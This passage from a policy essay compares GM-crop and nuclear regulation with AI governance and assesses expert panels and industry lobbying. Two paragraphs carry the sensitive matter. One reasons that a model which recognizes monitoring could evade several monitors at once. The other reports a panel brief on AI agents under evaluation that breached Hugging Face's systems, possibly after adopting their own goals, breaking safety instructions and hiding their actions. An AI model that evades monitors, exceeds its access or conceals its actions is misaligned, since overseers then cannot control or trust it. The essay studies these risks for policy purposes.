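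By then the EU had passed its new rules and resumed approvals, and a different stalemate had set in. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an expert agency founded in 2002, assesses each product. National governments then vote on it, and need a large majority to approve or reject it. They almost never reached one, so the Commission kept approving products, mostly for import as animal feed, without their support. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed letting farmers grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507, which EFSA had judged safe, and only five supported it. Because Germany and three others abstained, the opponents did not have enough votes to reject it. Under EU rules, the Commission was then supposed to approve the maize, but it left the application undecided.

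Neither side could be satisfied with this, because the experts' opinions did not get crops into fields and the votes of elected governments did not officially count as a refusal. In 2015 the EU began letting governments ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions soon used this opt-out. EFSA still decides whether a crop is safe, but governments can now refuse it without disputing the science.

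This arrangement comes closer than any other in these histories to separating risk assessment from risk acceptance. It works partly because maize stays roughly where it is planted. Spain could keep growing the one GM crop that the EU allows, an older insect-resistant maize, while barely exposing Austrians to it.

### A public debate and a field trial in Britain

The British government consulted the public while it reviewed the evidence. In the summer of 2003 it sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, with more than 600 local meetings. About 37,000 people sent in feedback forms, and just over half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues evaluated the debate in *A Deliberative Future?* (2004). They thought the debate had overstated the strength of opposition, because people with firm views were the most likely to attend.

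The organizers had expected this and had also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out about GM crops and met again. They came to see more possible benefits, especially for poor countries, but also became more worried about the risks and more doubtful of the companies and the government. By contrast, participants in recent deliberations on AI have tended to become more favorable to it as they learned. Learning does not reliably move lay people towards the experts' views. Its effect probably depends a great deal on what they hear and whom they already distrust.

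The farm-scale trials tested only whether GM crops would harm wildlife. Farmers split roughly 60 fields of each crop in two and planted one half with an ordinary variety and the other with a GM variety that could survive a powerful weedkiller. Researchers counted weeds, seeds and insects. In sugar beet and spring oilseed rape, the GM halves had fewer weeds and seeds, and fewer bees or butterflies. In maize, the GM halves had more wildlife.

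The inserted genes did this indirectly. A crop that tolerates a weedkiller lets farmers kill more weeds, which leaves less food for insects and birds. The result for maize was shaky because most farmers had sprayed the ordinary halves with atrazine, a harsh chemical that the EU was about to ban. Even so, the critics were right that a plant could be safe to eat and still be bad for the countryside. The government probably would not have run the trials without their pressure.

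In 2004 the government rejected the beet and rape and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

### Who was right about GM crops

A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined more than 900 studies and invited public comments for its 2016 report, *Genetically Engineered Crops*. It found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. Rates of cancer, obesity and several other diseases had not diverged between North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, and Western Europe, where they mostly had not.

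The committee was less impressed by some of the industry's other claims. US government data did not show that GM varieties had made national crop yields rise any faster. In many places, weeds had evolved resistance to the weedkiller farmers used with GM crops, and the committee called this resistance a major agricultural problem.

Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reached a more favorable conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), which combined 147 studies. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. Pesticide use fell by about 42 percent for insect-resistant crops but did not fall significantly for crops that tolerate weedkillers. Gains were also larger in developing countries, where farmers lose more of their harvest to insects. American farmers already had good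 ways to control pests, which helps explain how the two reviews can both be right.

Some of the studies compared farmers who had chosen GM seed with farmers who had not, and those who chose it may have been better farmers anyway. This is unlikely to explain the whole 22 percent difference.

As far as anyone can tell after 30 years, the experts were right to reject public fears that GM food was unsafe to eat. The critics were partly right about weeds and wildlife. The harm from Europe's refusal is harder to measure. Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that growing more GM crops could cut emissions by an amount equal to about 7.5 percent of those from EU agriculture, mostly because higher yields would reduce the need to farm new land elsewhere. But Qaim co-wrote the study, and its result depends on yield gains like those in the meta-analysis. European consumers hardly noticed any loss,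 because they could afford non-GM food and their farmers kept feeding livestock imported GM soy.

People elsewhere may have suffered more. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia's government refused GM maize that the United States had offered as aid. It cited health concerns, but also feared that the grain would get into local fields and that the country would lose its exports to Europe.

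### What the objectors objected to

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, thinks experts misunderstood the dispute over GM crops. He and three colleagues, led by Claire Marris, ran 55 discussion groups in five European countries around the end of the 1990s and published the results in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). Officials and scientists had assumed people were afraid because they knew too little or wanted zero risk. Participants did know little about genetics, but they took for granted that life involves risk and uncertainty. They asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators were strong enough to control large companies.

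A better estimate of the chance of an allergic reaction does not answer any of these questions. A farmer who objects to buying patented seed every year from one of a few corporations could accept EFSA's entire opinion and still vote against the maize. According to Wynne, officials who responded to such people with more risk studies were changing the subject and made them more suspicious.

His argument is convincing about many objectors but does not cover all of them. Many campaigners did say that GM food was dangerous, and people who worry about corporate power may come to believe false health claims because those claims seem to help their cause. Before 2015 the rules also encouraged claims of danger, because safety was nearly the only legal ground for a ban. Governments that disliked GM crops for other reasons therefore had to argue that the crops were unsafe.

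Europe's next decision about plant genetics partly supports Wynne. New genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can make small changes to a plant's own DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered these techniques. In 2023 the Commission proposed treating the resulting plants much like conventional ones if older breeding methods could have produced them. Negotiators for parliament and the national governments agreed on a text in December 2025, subject to formal votes in both bodies. It exempts such plants from most GM rules but keeps the existing rules, including the opt-out, for plants with more complicated changes.

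Patents were among the hardest issues to settle. Parliament had voted in 2024 to ban them on all plants made with these techniques, because many breeders and farmers feared a few firms would control the seed supply. The agreed text allows patents but requires companies to disclose them in a public database. More of the dispute was now about ownership, which politicians could bargain over openly.

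### What carries over to AI

The nuclear and GM experts had much better evidence than AI experts do. People have eaten GM food for three decades, and reactors have accumulated thousands of years of combined operation. Even Rasmussen, whose figure was probably too low, could draw on known failure rates for pumps and valves. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of extinction and have no comparable record to narrow the range. A government that rejected EFSA's opinion on the safety of 1507 maize was overriding a fairly firm finding, but rejecting a particular AI expert's estimate often means siding with another expert.

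People who judge AI models by their test results could repeat Rasmussen's mistake. His team calculated the risk from the failures it had listed, but the worst accidents involved failures that it had left out or thought independent. Suppose that testers estimate a 1 percent chance that a model will evade one monitor and a 1 percent chance that it will evade a second. The chance that it evades both is 1 in 10,000 if the two failures are independent, but it could be close to 1 percent if the model has learned to recognize monitoring in general. Regulators would do well to be suspicious of a very low calculated risk until somebody has searched for a common cause of failure.

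Germany's mistake is just as relevant to people who want to stop AI models. Parliament compared nuclear power with an energy supply it hoped to build, and for years got more coal than it had wanted. If regulators halt one company's model, its customers may wait, switch to a rival's model with weaker safeguards, or download one and run it without any. Anyone who recommends a halt should therefore have to say what people will use in the meantime. This objection mostly disappears if every capable model is under the same restriction.

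Stopping can also be harder to undo than it seems. By April 2025, 55 percent of Germans polled wanted to return to nuclear power (Shelton, 2025, *German poll*). In January 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a "serious strategic mistake" (Nuclear Engineering International), but two months later he said it was too late to reverse it. Crews were already dismantling reactors. Merz would also have needed votes from the far right, which he had ruled out relying on, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026).

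A paused AI model is easier to bring back than a reactor. Its developer can store the files at almost no cost and release them a year later. A long ban might scatter the engineers and investors, as Europe's resistance to GM crops helped persuade the chemical company BASF to move its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012, but the skills would survive somewhere. A dangerous release can be much harder to reverse than a pause once people have copied the model. Caution is therefore easier to justify with AI than it was with reactors, at least for a short delay. However, a later release would not help patients who die waiting for a cure.

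Like the people who breathed German coal smoke, those patients are hard to identify, so they cannot lobby or sue. Some of the smoke drifted across Germany's borders to people who had no vote there. Similarly, a slowdown that Americans choose could delay medicines for people in poorer countries. A legislature that wanted to avoid the German error could order an estimate of the deaths from delay to go with every estimate of the deaths from release, and publish both.

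Specialists are also less confident this time that their technology is safe. In the 1970s some physicists opposed nuclear power, and a few biologists warned against GM crops, but most specialists in each field considered the technology safe enough to use. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern machine learning, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. Rasmussen estimated that a reactor had a 0.005 percent chance of melting down in a given year and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none.

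Germany decided to phase out nuclear power in 2011 even though engineers had told Merkel that the country's reactors were better protected than Fukushima's. No comparable panel has told a government that superintelligence would be safe, and some of the people best qualified to sit on one think it might kill everybody. A politician who slowed AI down because voters were afraid would therefore not be repeating Germany's decision. The nuclear and GM cases are evidence about what happens when the public is more frightened than the experts, which may not be true of extinction from AI.

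## Government expert panels on AI and their influence

Several expert panels now advise governments on what AI might do. None of them can block a model or make a rule, so they have influence only if people with power choose to take their advice.

### Three tests for an adviser without power

David Cash and colleagues asked in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) why decision-makers act on some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They concluded that advice tends to work when it passes three tests:

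- Credibility: scientists consider the evidence and reasoning sound.
- Relevance: the advice answers a question that decision-makers have, while they can still use the answer.
- Legitimacy: the people affected believe that the advisers were unbiased and treated their views and interests fairly. This is perceived legitimacy, not a right to rule.

Improving advice on one test usually makes it worse on another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, is an example. To make its 2021 volume on physical science credible, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and dealt with about 78,000 review comments. Governments help choose the questions, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Their delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays only if no government blocks it. The authors can refuse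 wording that contradicts the full report. A government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as somebody else's propaganda.

Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, says the IPCC's cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate science has become more politicized. Delegates can also remove facts they dislike. In 2014 they cut from a summary the graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the material stayed in the full report. An AI panel that had started work when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and kept to the IPCC's schedule would still be about two years from finishing.

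### How to tell whether advice changed a decision

A citation is the easiest sign of influence to find but also the weakest, because a senator who has already decided to vote for a bill will still quote a scientist who supports it.

When a legislature adopts a panel's recommendation, this is stronger evidence of the panel's influence if the idea was new. For example, if a panel recommends ten measures and the legislature passes six, but five were already in the draft bill, the panel can take credit for at most one.

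The best evidence that expert advice had influence is that someone does what they had earlier refused or not planned to do, and both the timing and their stated reasons point to the advice. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. Within days, British ministers asked their climate advisers whether the country's legal target, an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gases by 2050, was still enough. The advisers recommended a 100 percent cut, and Parliament changed the law in June 2019. The report was not the only cause, because mass protests that spring pushed in the same direction, but it is very unlikely that the law would have changed when it did without the report.

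### The UN panel and its distance from governments

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a resolution adopted without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they must summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish shorter briefs. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI, so they can't assess autonomous weapons.

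Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any government influence. The result was much closer to what the richer countries wanted. The UN panel has to write its own rules and has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary of member states, which sets the IPCC's rules and approves its summaries.

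The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Governments could then have recorded objections without deleting anything from the report. The resolution does not provide for such a council.

Governments still have some indirect power over the panel. They appoint its members, three governments help pay for it, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review in the session that begins in September 2027.

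### Choosing the forty members

The Inquirer reports that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The UN's technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

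The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Ukraine abstained because the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a manager at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Britain supported the list but urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it.

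Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Most of the other members are academics. The panel's *Panel Members* page also lists four people with senior posts at the American technology companies Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence when a tenth of its members have their main jobs there. But a panel with no industry researchers would know less about the newest models, so the panel faces Cash's trade-off between credibility and perceived legitimacy.

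Publishing members' interests would help with that trade-off. The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, but has no provision for making the disclosures public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. They found no individual declarations from the UN panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Members would have been better placed to answer if they had already published their interests.

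### A report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel (2026) warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. It also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

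The members present all this as a "broad consensus" and say that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden object that the panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want it to publish rules for deciding when members disagree and to set out competing views. They also ask why the report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

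The criticism is fair on catastrophic risk but less so on jobs. The report cites an American study that found employment had fallen by roughly 15 percent among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, as well as Danish data that showed almost no effect. Readers can see that the evidence conflicts, although the panel is quick to attribute the difference to the two countries' institutions when the studies' methods might also explain it. On catastrophic risk, the executive summary says that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but not how likely the members think this is or how much they disagree. AI researchers disagree so widely about the chance of extinction that 40 experts could all accept the word "may" and still disagree about nearly everything a government should do in response.

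### Whether the definition of AI hides people

Other critics dislike the panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both terms in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored only "designed". The UN panel's definition describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

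Salvaggio argues that this wording makes a company's choices look like the machine's own behavior, and that governments will repeat the mistake in their policies. He blames the influence of Bengio, whose warnings about existential risk concern systems that act in ways their designers did not expect. Salvaggio thinks such warnings also give the companies free advertising by presenting their products as powerful.

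The definition leaves people out, and lawmakers copy such wording, as the EU did from the OECD. But a law can assign responsibility outside its definition of AI, as the AI Act does by placing duties on "providers" and "deployers", whom it defines separately. The panel also states in its report that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release are made inside private firms, and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A company is still responsible when a system it released behaves unexpectedly, just as a car maker is responsible for brakes that fail in a way no engineer foresaw. Still, the panel could meet most of the objection by adding half a sentence about who builds these systems and chooses their objectives.

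### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel published its first thematic brief on September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief examined an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarizes the findings. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and surroundings that allowed it to. The panel concluded that all three conditions had been present.

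The panel offered two explanations. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better passwords and firewalls would deal with the first problem but might not deal with the second, because a capable agent could plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

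The brief does very well on relevance because few scientific bodies have ever advised the world's governments so soon after an accident. It is weaker on the other two tests. The panel issued it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. No government had to approve the brief, which protected its findings from political editing but also means that no government is committed to them. The United States, where OpenAI is based, had voted against appointing the panel's members.

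### What governments did with the panel's work

The panel makes no recommendations, so its influence can't be measured by whether governments adopted them. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the chairs believed that recommending policies would politicize the panel's evidence. Any influence would have to show up as a change in what governments think or do.

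The panel's preliminary report may have given governments better words for a position they already held. It argued that poorer countries need the capacity to influence how AI develops, not just access to it. Governments discussed the report a few days later at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the official summary of that meeting, as CADE describes it, also called for moving beyond access towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI. But developing countries had asked for much the same thing when the Assembly appointed the panel in February. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were also the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

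Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a private policy forum in July said the panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Some also saw growing agreement about AI's risks across international meetings, and partly credited the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, an older project with a similar aim. These are informed observers' opinions about what people discussed, and the participants did not name a government that had changed its policy.

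The agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both panels could make the same mistakes. Bengio chairs both projects, the UN report cites the other one, and the two panels share much of their evidence.

A better test of the panel's influence will come in May 2027, when its next annual report goes to a second Dialogue in New York. The chairs are supposed to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. If the agreed text contains a finding from the panel that was missing from governments' 2026 submissions, the panel can reasonably claim to have influenced the agreement.

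### Three other panels

Other governments have set up expert bodies with quite different tasks.

| | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, in November 2023 | The AI Act of 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom, in September 2024 |
| Task | Summarize the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, without recommending policies | Advise the Commission and national authorities on general-purpose AI, and issue alerts | Recommend principles for governing frontier models |
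| Members | About 100 experts under Bengio, with an advisory panel of government nominees | Up to 60 experts, chosen by the Commission, who must be independent of AI providers | Three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, with other scholars |
| Handling of disagreement | The text describes competing views | The Act leaves the procedure to a later regulation | Public comments on a draft, but no separate dissents in the final report |

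### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the UN panel's task but involves governments more. In the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The experts kept full discretion over the content, so governments can comment on it but can't veto it (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

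It has also reported disagreement more openly. The first full edition, from January 2025, said that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others think its probability is modest but that it deserves attention because it would be so severe.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report was timed for a summit in Paris that February. The US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The United States then declined to back the report's 2026 edition. The report had answered a question that governments asked at Bletchley in 2023, but by 2025 some of them had lost interest in the question, which advisers can't prevent by using careful methods.

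Many later documents cite the international report, including the assessments by the UN panel and the California working group. The California citation is more interesting because that group's advice affected a law. The international report therefore plausibly influenced that law, though only slightly, since the California group drew on many other sources.

### Europe's power to raise an alert

Unlike the other bodies, the EU's scientific panel has a formal way to start an official inquiry. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

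The Commission may act on an alert but does not have to, so the panel can only advise, although its advice is awkward to ignore. The Act also requires members to publish declarations of their interests, which should help people see them as legitimate.

No alert appears to have become public, so no decision can be attributed to the panel yet. If it does issue an alert, its influence should be easier to trace than the UN panel's. An alert has a date and must give reasons, and anyone who can see the file could check whether the Commission was already investigating the model. The EU could strengthen the power without letting experts rule by requiring the Commission to answer each alert within, say, 30 days and publish its reasons if it decides not to act. Elected governments and the Parliament would then know when officials had overruled the specialists, and could ask why.

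### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The same day, he announced that he would work with leading experts on a better approach. The experts' final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents, and assessments by independent third parties. The group did not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

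Wiener already had a new and much narrower bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July he expanded it and said publicly that he was following the working group's recommendations. The new version required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed the final bill in September 2025, and its opening findings mention the working group with approval.

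That mention in the law is weak evidence of the group's influence by itself. The whistleblower protections are not evidence of it either, because Wiener had proposed them before the group reported. The duties on transparency and incident reporting are better evidence, because Wiener added them within weeks of the report and gave it as his reason. He did not need the experts to think of them, since SB 1047 had contained similar duties in 2024. But Governor Newsom was now more likely to sign, because he had chosen the experts himself and it would have been embarrassing to veto a bill built on their advice.

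The group therefore probably changed a decision, mainly by making an existing idea acceptable to the person who had blocked it. It had advantages that a global panel lacks. A single official had asked for the advice, he had the power to act on it, and a bill was pending. The group also needed the approval of far fewer people, though models covered by California's rules have users all over the world.

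Even in California the experts did not get everything they recommended. The July version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law as passed requires companies to say how far they used outside evaluators, but they may choose not to use any.

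## Whether AI experts are independent of industry, funders and parties

Critics of the AI companies could describe the removal of the audit requirement from California's SB 53 as capture, and critics of the bill could reply that activists had already captured the experts whose advice it followed, but both accusations are hard to prove.

### A strict test for capture

Observers blame capture for nearly every failure of regulation, often on thin evidence, according to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They think anyone who alleges it should show three things:

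- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that critics could show the account to be mistaken
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the interest group
- that the group intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Neither influence nor benefit alone meets this test. A company can benefit from a rule that officials wrote for good reasons or by mistake. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to share the railroads' views and would protect them from harsher laws. The letter proves only that one lawyer expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture occurred.

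Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests make regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or replace them entirely. People who allege capture often demand abolition, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

Removing the audit requirement from SB 53 fits the second part of the test, because it spared companies a duty. Whether it fits the first part is arguable, since a reasonable legislator could have thought auditors were not yet good enough to be worth their cost. The removal alone does not show who caused it.

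In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using laws that Congress has passed and courts have upheld as a guide to the public interest. This works badly for frontier AI because Congress has passed hardly any laws on it. If companies persuaded legislators to do nothing, there would be no law to compare policy with.

### Companies' share of AI research

AI experts depend heavily on companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70 percent of new American AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that companies owned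 about 80 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, up from 40 percent in 2019.

Most conference papers in 2020 still had no author from industry, so a government that wants independent advice on machine learning in general can find plenty of qualified people. It will have much more trouble finding independent people who have trained a frontier model.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and policymakers' dependence on the companies' expertise make AI especially prone to capture.

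For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academics, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

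These interviews can show where to look for influence, but they record what 17 people believe about it, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting would be particularly hard to detect with Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company that gets Congress to spend a year discussing competition with China may never have to ask a senator to vote against a safety bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a better documented case. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban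 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

If the legislature's text is the measure of the public interest, policy clearly moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. The industry clearly intended this shift, but it is less certain that the industry caused it, because Hochul had other reasons to want changes. Matching California's law would spare companies two sets of rules, and President Trump was threatening states that regulated AI. This is therefore a plausible case of weak capture. Even the weakened law created duties on safety plans and incident reports that New York had not had before.

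The bill's co-author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, opposed him. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and the network's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

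According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

The industry's spending had little obvious effect elsewhere. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle. A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive general election race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,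 said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

However, election results may be the wrong measure of the industry's success, because they don't count bills that legislators were deterred from writing. A legislator in another state who is considering an AI bill now knows that it could attract $8 million of hostile advertising.

### The same test for advocates

Public First gets money from an AI company and campaigns for regulation, which some critics consider just as suspicious. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can also capture a regulator, if they value something such as safety more than the public does and bend policy to match.

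Philanthropists have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which is financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, had raised $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 Politico revealed that Open Philanthropy was also financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that the fellows might steer Congress towards speculative dangers and towards licensing rules that would suit Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

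These ties justify questions, but the charge of capture is harder to sustain on the second part of the test. Congress has never passed the licensing law that the fellows supposedly wanted. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, is a stronger example of influence. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, helped to draft it. But it is hard to argue that the public had an interest in the government knowing less about the most powerful models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An advocacy group that could impose a long ban on AI against the public's wishes would come much closer to capture.

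### Whether fear of AI serves the companies

The more popular accusation is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or to get rules that keep out smaller rivals. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives three replies. The first is that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

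Second, Alexander points out that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a long debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Third, Alexander thinks a plot of this kind would be a very stupid way to make money.

His second reply shows that Amodei's fear is probably sincere, but sincere people can still favor rules that help them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. When Southern states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their competitors for a day. The bootleggers profited even though the Baptists were sincere. An AI company could have both motives, sincerely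 fearing the technology while profiting from rules that restrict its competitors.

Looking at whom a particular rule would burden is more informative. Suppose a government required an approval process that cost every developer $20 million. That would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 20 percent for a start-up that earns $100 million, so the large company might welcome it. By contrast, the main duties of SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law is a poor way to keep start-ups out of the market.

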